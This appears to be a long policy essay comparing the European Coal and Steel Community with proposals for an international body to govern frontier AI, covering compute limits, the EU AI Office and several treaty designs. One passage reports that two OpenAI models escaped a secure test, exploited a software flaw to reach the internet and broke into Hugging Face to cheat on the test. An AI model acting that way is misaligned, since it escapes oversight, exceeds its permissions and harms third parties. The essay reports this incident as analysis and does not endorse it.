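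- The Andean countries had created a court on the European model in 1979, whose rulings on common rules bind national judges. Most of its cases have concerned trademarks and patents.
- Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania signed a new treaty in 1999. The revived East African Community has a customs union, an assembly and a court to which private citizens can complain, while the heads of state still decide by consensus.

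Judges contributed a great deal to European integration, so the Andean court is the most informative of these cases. It resembled the European court and had similar powers, but it has had little influence outside one specialised field of law.

### Five conditions and four cases

The following table compares the six in 1957 with the three groups that failed:

| Condition | The six | LAFTA | Central America | East Africa |
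|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much trade with one another before union | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| No member far behind in industry | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Free parties, firms and unions | Yes | In some countries | Mainly in Costa Rica | Weakening after independence |
| Someone able and willing to pay losers | Yes | No | No | Barely |
| Secure against war with one another | Yes | Mostly | No | Doubtful by the 1970s |

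NATO and American troops dealt with the last condition for the six, so their common institutions did not have to. Integration alone could not do this elsewhere. The World Bank's *Regional Integration and Development* warns that regional agreements are not always effective routes to peace, and Uganda and Tanzania went to war in 1978, the year after the East African Community collapsed.

The six did well on all five conditions and the others did badly on most, so the comparison can't show which condition mattered. Other differences between the regions follow the same pattern. Malamud suggests that South American presidents controlled integration from the start, while in Europe the common institutions came first and heads of government began meeting regularly only in 1974. Europe was also richer and was growing fast.

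Schmitter admits that there are few cases and that everything in them tends to change at once. Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold proposed treating each decision inside the European Community as a separate case, which would give many more cases. Schmitter replied that decisions taken in the same system are too similar to add much variety.

The Latin American cases were not independent of the European one either. *Latin American Regional Integration*, a review of research, notes that theories based on European experience influenced both what Latin American governments did and how scholars judged it. The governments copied timetables and tariff cuts from Europe, where the member countries were already one another's main customers.

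The order of events within each case is better evidence than the totals. Honduras and Nicaragua complained about unequal gains before the war, and Uganda and Tanzania did so before Amin took power. LAFTA's largest members lost interest after their other exports had recovered. In all three cases, governments complained at the time about unequal gains without enough compensation, which makes these a likelier cause than poverty or presidential rule. But the Central American and East African schemes survived the complaints for years, until a war and a coup made cooperation between particular governments impossible.

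## Would governing frontier AI create pressure to govern neighbouring areas?

A body that governed only frontier AI would keep running into problems outside its remit, as the High Authority did with lorry rates and turnover taxes. Functional spillover starts when such problems create pressure to extend the body's authority. But the six governments also tolerated many of these problems, and they let Belgium temporarily leave the common rules for coal. Tracing what goes wrong with a single AI rule can help show whether governments would be likely to extend the body's authority or tolerate the problems.

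### A limit on training runs

Suppose a group of governments creates a body that licenses large training runs, the long computations in which an AI model learns from data. Training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations requires the body's permission. If a specialised chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, it does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day, so a company would reach the limit by running about 11,600 chips for 100 days. Inspectors can find a building with that many chips in it, but companies could get round the limit in at least five ways.

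A company that could not get a licence might move to a country outside the agreement and buy its chips there. To prevent this, the body would need a say over chip exports, which are a matter of trade policy and also of defence, because armies want the same chips. Governments would probably report chip sales to the body but still decide for themselves who may buy. Euratom developed in much the same way. Governments never accepted its monopoly on nuclear fuel, but its inspections lasted.

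The company could also stay at home and rent chips in a foreign data centre. The limit would then have to apply to the company wherever it trains, and the body would need cloud providers to report their largest customers. I expect governments would agree to this, because providers already keep billing records and no government would have to give up a national policy. But a customer could train for 25 days with each of four providers and stay under the limit at every one, so the body would have to compare their records. Providers in countries outside the agreement could still refuse to supply theirs.

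### Better algorithms

Better training methods are harder to deal with. Suppose they become three times as efficient every year. The model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would then need far fewer:

| Years later | Operations for the same model | Chips running for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 11,600 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,900 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 430 |

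The body could lower its limit every year, but by the third year it would be licensing universities and small companies. It could instead try to control research into better methods, but it would then have to supervise scientists and what they publish. Governments would probably lower the limit once or twice, then either tolerate the gap or drop the rule.

Although the threefold rate is invented, the problem it illustrates is real. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported on 4 December that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what AI models can do. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so Anthropic would not have needed a licence for them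 under the rule in the example.

Within a day, people who follow AI policy were arguing about what this meant for international agreements. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new training methods public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every group of chips large enough to use them. If a dangerous model needs fewer chips than the plan's designers thought, secret projects become easier and a pause can't last as long.

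Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed. He pointed out that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more. He guessed that methods new in 2026 make compute about three times as effective. A model that previously took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would then take 10²⁶, which still requires many chips.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each input, might make a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A small laboratory that copied the design would gain much less than a large one, so the table above probably overstates how quickly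 small groups would catch up. A limit on compute would still slow small groups down, though for less time than its designers might hope.

### Compute used after training, and open models

Companies first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. A limit that counted only pretraining would miss the capability that reinforcement learning adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. On an index of capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of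 its own.

The body could count both stages, but then companies might do more of the work in experiments, or have existing models produce training material. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define which uses of compute a limit should cover. They note that counting everything an AI company does would be simple and hard to evade. They prefer a narrower definition, so that companies can spend the rest of their compute on safety and on giving outsiders access, but they would rather count doubtful cases.

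The body's authority would probably widen here, because it would be dealing with the same companies and could use the same inspectors. It probably wouldn't extend to how customers use the models. A finished model can often do better if it works on a problem for longer, but governments are unlikely to let an international body limit how long an accountant or a programmer may use one.

A company can also publish its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and then anyone can download and adapt the model. The body could require permission before publication. To control copies already in circulation, it would need authority over the websites that host models and eventually over people's own computers, and governments would surely tolerate the gap instead. They might even weaken the licensing rules if a company outside the agreement gave away a model as good as the licensed ones,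 because companies inside it would ask why only they needed licences. When foreign steel undercut the Community's producers, the High Authority could raise the duty on it, but duties can't keep out a model that people download for free.

### Compute and coal

Compute resembles coal in that the whole AI industry needs it and a common authority can count it. The comparison is imperfect, because steelmakers in 1950 could not do without coke, while by Kaplan's account an AI company with better methods can do without some of its chips. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need it to find out which new methods work.

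Coal after 1958 is a closer match. Governments never extended the High Authority's powers to oil as buyers switched to it, though neofunctionalists might have expected them to. If controlling compute becomes a less effective way to control AI, a body that governs compute may likewise lose influence instead of gaining new powers. The match isn't exact, since coal was losing buyers and compute is not.

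AI is also harder for officials to measure than coal and steel. The High Authority could weigh coal at the pithead. An AI body could use electricity bills to find undeclared data centres, much as the Commission used them to check steel firms' output. But inspectors who found a data centre still wouldn't know what its owners had trained there. Kaplan reports that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have usually been too high, so outsiders have not accurately measured even compute, the easiest part of the industry to count.

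Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Only the last resembles a tonnage of coal or steel, and all three require access to a company's internal records.

Other measures are open to manipulation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing development. They point out that companies could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was. Poor measures would push inspectors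 to look at more of what a company does, including its code, staff and experiments. This is pressure to deepen authority over AI companies rather than extend it to other industries.

The number of firms also matters. Haas expected the many coal and steel producers in the six countries to form cross-border associations that would lobby for common rules. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. A frontier AI body with a small staff can get to know all of them, but companies that large don't need an association to be heard, because each can go straight to a minister or president.

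Coal's users were also organised. Steelmakers and railways bought it in bulk, and the High Authority had to consult users about quotas. Businesses that use AI for bookkeeping, diagnosis and programming belong to associations of accountants, hospitals and software firms. A hospital association with a complaint about an AI tool will probably take it to the health ministry, which it already deals with. The association has little reason to ask for an AI authority with wider powers, and the ministry has even less reason to do so.

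### Spreading authority or sharing it out

General-purpose AI is used in almost every field, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. On one view, authority over AI is bound to spread. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists uses that the EU's main AI law treats as high-risk, including scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and assisting surgeons. A body responsible for AI in all these uses would soon take positions on schools, employers, banks and hospitals. If a flaw in one model appeared in banks and hospitals at the same time, neither the bank supervisor nor the health ministry could fix it, because neither could inspect the model.

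On the other view, governments will divide the regulation of AI among their existing ministries. Electricity is also used in almost every sector, but grid regulators don't approve hospital ventilators. Bank supervisors already understand lending, so they can also check the AI that banks use for it.

The first view is stronger for the models and the second for their uses. No existing ministry has the staff or access to test a frontier model, so a common body would fill a gap, as the High Authority partly did when it replaced the Ruhr Authority. In lending or medicine, it would have to displace existing regulators. The second view would be weaker if sector regulators kept tracing accidents to models and could do nothing about them. They would then have their own reasons to want a stronger AI body, though they would more likely want it to help them than to replace them.

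### Platforms and recovery money

The EU's recent digital policy offers some evidence. Heidebrecht (2025), in *Digital Policy as a Driver of Integration*, studied two cases in which the European Commission gained power. The first was the EU's two 2022 laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The second was the pandemic recovery fund of about €670 billion, which required governments to spend at least 20 per cent of the money on digital projects.

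He found clearer spillover in platform regulation. National authorities enforced the EU's earlier data protection law, and bottlenecks slowed enforcement. Under the 2022 laws, the Commission itself supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover under the first law and 10 per cent under the second, or 20 per cent for repeated breaches. Germany and France had passed their own laws on online content, found that these did not work well alone, and came to favour common rules. Ireland, where several large technology companies have their European headquarters, was more sceptical.

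Governments bargained much harder over the recovery fund. Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden wanted strict conditions and more loans in place of grants, and the deal became possible once Germany backed France. The Commission benefited from the result, and its argument that digital and green investment belonged together helped win support for the plan. But Heidebrecht thinks bargaining between governments explains this case better than spillover does.

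He puts the difference down to four conditions. The last column of this table applies them to AI in the EU and is not his:

| Condition | Platform rules | Digital spending | AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| National rules clash or fail across borders | Yes | Less clearly | Yes |
| The Commission already has powers in the field | Yes | No | Yes, over models |
| Governments see a threat from outside | Yes | Yes | Yes |
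| Little public controversy, and a favourable mood | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Heidebrecht interviewed only six people: three policy advisers in the European Parliament, a Commission analyst, an adviser to a European party and a former member of the Parliament. None of them worked for a national government, although part of his argument is that national governments changed their minds. He could also draw on governments' position papers, but these rarely record why a minister changed their mind.

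Heidebrecht chose platform regulation partly because the theory was most likely to work there, and the Commission ended up stronger in both cases, so his study can't show how often the same pressures fail to strengthen it. An intergovernmentalist could also explain the platform laws, since France and Germany already regulated platforms at home and had an interest in making everyone else do the same. Heidebrecht warns that all four conditions can change, for example if the United States put pressure on Ireland. He did not study the EU's AI rules, which are a newer and harder test of the theory.

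### The AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and can do many tasks. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, it can demand documents, test models, ask for access to them and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as now the world's top AI regulator.

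Days before the AI Office's powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test. They had used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. The incident linked model testing, cybersecurity and the hosting of open models, and functional spillover depends on links of this sort. It can't explain the AI Office's powers, though, because the AI Act dates from 2024.

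The Act's drafters anticipated one of the gaps described above. As adopted, the Act presumed that a model posed a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the limit in the example. But it also required the Commission to adjust that figure as algorithms and chips improved, and let it designate models on other grounds. This gave the Commission some discretion, so that it would not have to ask for a new law each time.

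### What the 2026 law changed

In July 2026 a second law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed the AI Office's remit. The Office already had powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It now supervises them exclusively, and its authority also covers systems built by another company in the same group. It gained exclusive authority over AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines too. The law makes exceptions, which these cases illustrate:

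| What needs supervising | Who does it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot built by the model's own developer | AI Office |
| An AI feature inside a very large online platform | AI Office |
| A job-application sorter that another firm builds on the model | National authority |
| The developer's own software for running a power grid | National authority |
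| The developer's own software in a medical device | National authority |
| A bank's system for deciding on loans | National authority |

National authorities also continue to supervise police forces, border agencies and courts. So the AI Office's authority extends from a model to products made by the same company, but mostly stops where another regulator was already active. This is roughly what we would expect if the first view is right about models and the second is right about uses.

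This is wider authority, but it isn't good evidence of functional spillover. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, the Commission announced the proposal on 19 November 2025, more than eight months before the AI Office could enforce anything against a model developer. Nobody had yet seen the old remit fail in practice, and the same objection applies to Beyen's customs union. The extension looks more like cultivated spillover, because the Commission proposed a larger role for its own office. The part on platforms fits Heidebrecht's second condition, because the Commission already supervised those platforms under the Digital Services Act. Even there, the law partly separates the two roles, since officials may use information collected under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

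The law also extended the AI Act to a new subject. From December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers said they added the ban because "nudification" apps were spreading. Common authority grew here in response to a public harm, and it would probably have done so whether or not the rules on general-purpose models worked.

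Other changes went the opposite way. The lawmakers moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope and told the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the separate law on machines. The Commission may also exempt products such as medical devices, toys and lifts from parts of the AI Act where the older product law protects people equally well. It lost some powers to set detailed common rules, including the power to impose a template for companies' plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale.

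The biggest retreat was the delay to the duties for high-risk AI. The law postponed those for uses such as recruitment and exam scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The text explains the delay mainly by the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that governments had to set up to enforce the rules. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and writes that Brussels only gained time.

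This postponement is the best evidence so far of how the EU responds when part of its AI policy doesn't work. Weak national enforcement of data protection law helped persuade governments to let the Commission enforce the next set of rules itself. With high-risk AI, national authorities were late and lawmakers gave them more time, handing work to the AI Office only for systems connected to its existing remit. The comparison is not quite fair, because centralising would not have produced the missing standards. Governments also took several years to lose patience with data protection enforcement, and they may yet do the same with AI.

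The AI Office would struggle to take on more now. The law entitles it to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget procedure, so its wider remit came with no guarantee of more staff. National authorities can now ask the Office to act against a system it supervises, and it must reply within four months. If a backlog of requests builds up, the Office will have a good case for hiring more staff, but that alone won't give governments a reason to put it in charge of banks or hospitals.

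## Would governments let a frontier AI body widen its powers?

Pressure to widen an AI body's powers would fail if governments refused to act on it, as they did when the High Authority asked for coal quotas in 1959. For frontier AI, US consent matters most. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. Several writers have still described what a common body might look like, and seven European governments have just announced a small one.

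### Five proposals

Only one of the five proposals most similar to the ECSC names it as a model. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) with "ECSC-style decision-making". The IOCCR would gather most of the world's frontier compute at a few secure sites and coordinate the development of advanced AI there.

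The philosopher Will MacAskill prefers Intelsat as a model, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he sketches a project in which the United States and its allies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

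*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) bases its proposals on how nuclear energy is governed. Governments would regulate large training runs in their own countries, and an agency like the IAEA would check their rules. Belfield also wants an American-led partnership of governments and companies to carry out the largest training runs.

Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to train frontier models together. They cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus, the aircraft maker that several European governments backed.

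The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the only one with funding. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), its backers launched it in Paris on 2 December as a non-profit research laboratory. Five of its seven founding states also founded the ECSC. The other two are Finland and Poland, and Belgium is the only ECSC founder not among the seven.

| Proposal | Members | Powers | Who decides | Expiry or exit |
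|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOCCR | Any willing states, ideally including the US and China | Holds most frontier compute and bans AI research above a set amount of compute elsewhere | A strong executive that a parliament can dismiss; harsher penalties need more states' support | Hands compute back to states as trust grows |
| MacAskill's project | The US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany; others can buy in | Builds AGI; members need permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations | Votes follow investment, with 52 per cent for the US; major decisions need two-thirds | A new treaty within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner |
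| Belfield's agency | States with frontier AI rules | Certifies national rules | National regulators approve training runs | A state without a certificate can't import advanced chips |
| Abecassis and colleagues' partnership | Middle powers that choose to join | Trains models | Appointed managers, overseen by governments | For the founders to settle |
| EFAI | Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission | Runs a laboratory | For its statutes to settle | For its statutes to settle |

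EFAI's statutes matter because the body that will run it does not exist yet. The founders plan to use a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium. Eight member states have used the same legal form to share digital services for education, according to the European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education*.

CERN and Airbus are good models for building something together, but a laboratory doesn't need authority over other firms. The ECSC's High Authority gave orders to coal companies rather than mining coal itself. The ECSC is therefore a useful comparison for the IOCCR and for MacAskill's and Belfield's proposals, which would restrict what companies and governments may do, and much less useful for EFAI.

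The voting rules in MacAskill's project would let the United States, with 52 per cent of the shares, pass any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority, which is meant to constrain it. The other eight founders hold 15 per cent between them, so all nine together have 67 per cent, just over two-thirds. But companies can buy shares that carry no votes. If companies bought the 23 per cent on offer to new members, and the countries that share the last 10 per cent did not vote, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 67 votes, or 78 per cent. It could then pass major decisions alone too, if the project counted only the votes cast.

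MacAskill's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but his draft treaty leaves out this safeguard. The draft also lets the project change the limit of 10²⁷ operations and does not list such a change among the major decisions. The American government could apparently lower the limit by itself, bringing more of its allies' companies under the project's control.

MacAskill deliberately gives the United States so much power because he thinks it would not join otherwise. That makes American consent more plausible and allied consent less so, although he argues that the allies would otherwise have no say at all.

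### Six neighbours and two rivals

In 1951 the United States protected all six ECSC members and wanted them to agree, but gave up nothing itself. In an AI body it would give up more than any other member, and no stronger country could reassure it or push it to sign. The United States is rich enough to meet Walter Mattli's condition that a leading state be able to pay members that lose out, but it has the least reason to want the body.

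France and Germany had also been enemies, only five years before Schuman's announcement. But West Germany was an occupied country that gained equal standing by signing the treaty, and France expected to lose its hold on the Ruhr anyway. Neither the United States nor China is in a similar position. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes Washington would refuse to include it, though he would encourage it to join later. Belfield puts agreements with adversaries in the last phase of his American-led partnership.

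A frontier AI body would also intrude more on defence than the ECSC did. Coal and steel went into weapons, but the ECSC had no say over defence, and the French parliament refused to ratify the treaty for a common army. Euratom avoided interfering with defence by keeping its inspectors out of weapons plants. An AI body would struggle to separate civilian from military work in the same way, because one model can both write payroll software and find flaws in an enemy's computer network. If the body exempted military work, a government could call any training run military. Without an exemption, governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their most secret data centres.

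The United States already treats its best AI models as a matter of national security. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a June 2026 US order that required Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

The gains from cooperation are harder to share as well. Suppose a common body made computing 10 per cent more productive for everyone. The American share would rise from 75 units to 82.5, and China's from 15 to 16.5. If the two governments cared only about how much they could produce, both would sign, as France and West Germany did. But if each expects the leader in AI to dominate the other, the gap between them matters more, and it would grow from 60 units to 66. China would then refuse to sign, and the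 United States would refuse a scheme that narrowed the gap.

The best reply is that fear can also make governments cooperate. MacAskill thinks countries that saw AGI coming soon, and expected to lose all influence if someone else built it first, would accept things that look impossible today. This is plausible for countries that are behind, but less so for the leader, which would have to fear its own technology or a rival's sabotage more than it valued its lead.

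The six founding states signed the Treaty of Paris without knowing exactly who would gain, which made signing easier. With AI, everyone can already see who has the chips, but not who will have the best methods in five years. That remaining uncertainty could still make a treaty easier to sign.

### A pool without the leading states

Without the United States or China, a common body could not license the training runs that matter most, because the companies doing them would be outside its jurisdiction. The Coal and Steel Community would have had a similar problem without the Ruhr. The AI body could still build models, buy chips and bargain.

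Abecassis and colleagues think middle powers could reach the frontier. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this includes people who moved to American laboratories and would have to be persuaded to leave. They also project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, though they warn that their figures are rough.

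Other experts would rather governments did not try to build their own frontier models. Brookings notes that five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. It recommends that middle powers concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other places where buyers care who controls the system. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, focuses on guaranteed access to foreign models because a successful European project would cost so much. In the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*, experts also call weaker models an imperfect substitute for frontier ones and want Europe to work out what leverage it has.

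EFAI is small, but it would have more computing power than its budget suggests. It starts with a little over €1 billion, of which private partners such as the American chip company AMD have promised €800 million over five years. Governments also plan to give it 100 million hours of chip time a year, or about 11,400 chips running day and night. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, as assumed earlier, that comes to 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations a year. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so on paper EFAI could train three models of that size every year.

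In practice the lab would need most of that time for experiments, and it doesn't have Anthropic's methods. It also says it will look beyond the language models Anthropic builds. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it is expected to begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

The most likely problem for EFAI is the one that ruined Euratom's research programme, when each government wanted contracts and laboratories worth as much as it had paid in. Brookings reports that EU members already compete over where to put computing centres, whose company will lead and who will get the jobs. The EU could not easily outbid its members, because every one of them must agree to its long-term budget.

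Middle powers acting together could have more influence by buying or regulating AI than by building it. The EU's AI Office can fine American companies because they sell in Europe. But Juijn warns in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* that if compute becomes scarce, American companies will have little reason to keep serving Europeans. They would then sell to the customers who pay the most and cause them the least trouble.

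Some members would have another kind of leverage, because American AI depends on Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory chips and Japanese materials. MacAskill lists a threat to withhold such supplies among the ways to bring the United States into a common project. Brookings thinks such a threat would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. Brookings is probably right while AI looks like an ordinary industry, since the threat would hurt both sides. For example, Japan's flagship AI project, Noetra, plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia.

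### Europe divides over Pax Silica

Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and computing for AI, shows how hard it is for Europeans to agree even on a pact with no binding powers. According to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Finland and Sweden had already joined on their own when Germany, the Netherlands and Greece announced in June 2026 that they would take part. France objected that the pact would "colonize Europe", but the EU as a whole joined late that month. The Commission said the declaration was a political statement and not legally binding.

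Washington may see it differently. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which calls signing Pax Silica a commitment and bars signatories from "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The letter was mainly aimed at a rival organisation that China launched in July with 29 founding members, but Brookings says the wording is broad enough to cover a European or Asian project unrelated to China. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. In November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported European opposition to an American plan to upgrade the alliance.

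In 1950 the United States welcomed a European body that it did not belong to. If the draft letter reflects current policy, it now wants allies to join an American one and may object to alternatives. Germany, Finland and the Netherlands are in both Pax Silica and EFAI, so they would be the first to learn whether Washington objects. Washington will probably tolerate a research laboratory with an American chip company among its founders, but it would be much less likely to accept a European body with power over American companies' models.

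### Borrowing the ECSC's safeguards

The ECSC's design offers four ways to make governments more comfortable with a common authority, and each works less well for AI.

The Dutch insisted on a Council of Ministers in 1951, and in 1959 it blocked the coal quotas. A similar council could stop an AI body from acting when it most needed to. Under the IOCCR, a large enough minority of states, perhaps 30 per cent, could instead switch off the IOCCR's computers, and a minority could also impose a pause in development against the body's wishes. Under a 30 per cent rule in 1959, Belgium and the Netherlands could have imposed a cut in coal output on the other four members. France and West Germany would hardly have signed a treaty that allowed this, and the United States has even more to lose because it owns most of the computers.

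MacAskill's draft leaves enforcement to a two-thirds vote, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could block any action against itself. An independent court would treat large and small members alike. But governments know that in 1963 the European Court used a tariff dispute to give private firms rights that three of the six governments had argued against. They would probably accept only a court with a narrow job, such as deciding within days whether inspectors may enter a building, as the president of the Court of Justice does for Euratom.

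German and Dutch coal producers could compensate Belgian mines by paying into a fund because the mines' losses were financial. MacAskill's proposed project would reserve 10 per cent of its shares for countries that obey the rules, with half divided equally and half by population. If 150 countries with 6 billion people qualified and the project made a profit of $100 billion a year, a country of 60 million would get about 0.083 per cent, or $83 million, which is less than $1.50 a person. The profits from AGI might be far larger, but money would not reassure a government worried about its rivals' weapons.

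**An expiry date.** Governments can lend a power more easily than give it away, which may have made the 1980 steel quotas easier to accept. But when the Treaty of Paris expired in 2002, members still had steel industries to take back. A country that had stopped training its own models for ten years would have few researchers left and might never catch up. MacAskill's five-year deadline starts when someone builds AGI, and he leaves any dispute about that date to a committee of experts. The United States could have good reason to argue that the five years had not started.

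An expiry date would suit a frontier AI body's emergency powers better than its inspection powers. Euratom's research programmes shrank when they came up for renewal, while its permanent inspections survived.

### Telling members where it leads

Governments may be less willing to join a body if they expect it to widen its powers. Schuman openly called his plan a first step towards a European federation, which six governments accepted but Britain did not. The ECSC could manage without Britain, but an AI body that deterred the United States from joining would leave out three-quarters of the world's computing capacity.

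Some proposals are just as open about their ambitions. Belfield expects the first rules to "generate their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes", which is very close to functional spillover. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance* proposes a consortium that would begin by collecting data on who owns compute and prepare for a later body that controls access to it. A government that dislikes the later body therefore has a reason to refuse the data. The IOCCR's ban on outside research would extend automatically as better algorithms made smaller amounts of compute dangerous, so members would be agreeing in advance to a boundary that might move every year.

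Neofunctionalists used to assume that governments would take the first step toward integration without seeing where it led. Governments are less likely to do that now, because their ministries can study seventy years of European integration, as Britain's did before it left. Still, EU governments knew this history when they gave the European Central Bank responsibility for supervising banks in 2014. They did it because the alternative looked worse. Knowing where a step leads deters governments only when they think they can do without it.

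Governments could let a body widen its powers without agreeing in advance to every extension. Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* describes an organisation that starts with a few basic functions and adds optional protocols, which states can sign or ignore. Governments would keep a veto over its basic ethical standards. This would reassure nervous members, but the states with the most advanced AI could sign the easy protocols and skip the ones that bind them. Britain's association with the ECSC, which was a little like this, achieved little.

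### Whether it should expand at all

There is a serious case against widening common authority over AI, although most writing on spillover treats wider authority as progress. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. This would not require a vote, because the project would have far more scientific, economic and military capacity than any state.

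If the High Authority set a bad price for steel, firms ignored it or sued, and governments could refuse it new powers. Member governments might not be able to correct an AI body that held most of the world's compute and its best models. MacAskill, who tentatively favours an international project, names concentration of power as one of his main worries, along with slow decisions and bureaucracy. The IOCCR's off-switches are meant to guard against abuse of such power, but they would work only if governments noticed the abuse in time, agreed to act, and still controlled the switches.

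The objection is strongest against a body that both builds AI and polices everyone else's. It would have the most capable models and the right to stop competitors, and it would gain from using that right often. Belfield's agency carries less of this risk because it would inspect other people's models rather than build its own. But he also proposes a partnership to build frontier models, so he would need to keep the agency and the partnership well separated.

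A body that couldn't change its rules would fail for a different reason, because a fixed limit on compute allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Governments could let inspectors look more closely at frontier models, and lower the compute limit by a vote, without giving the body any say over hospitals, schools or banks. Schmitter called this build-up, and it would avoid many of the objections to a body that spreads into other fields. But the body would still need the United States to admit the inspectors.
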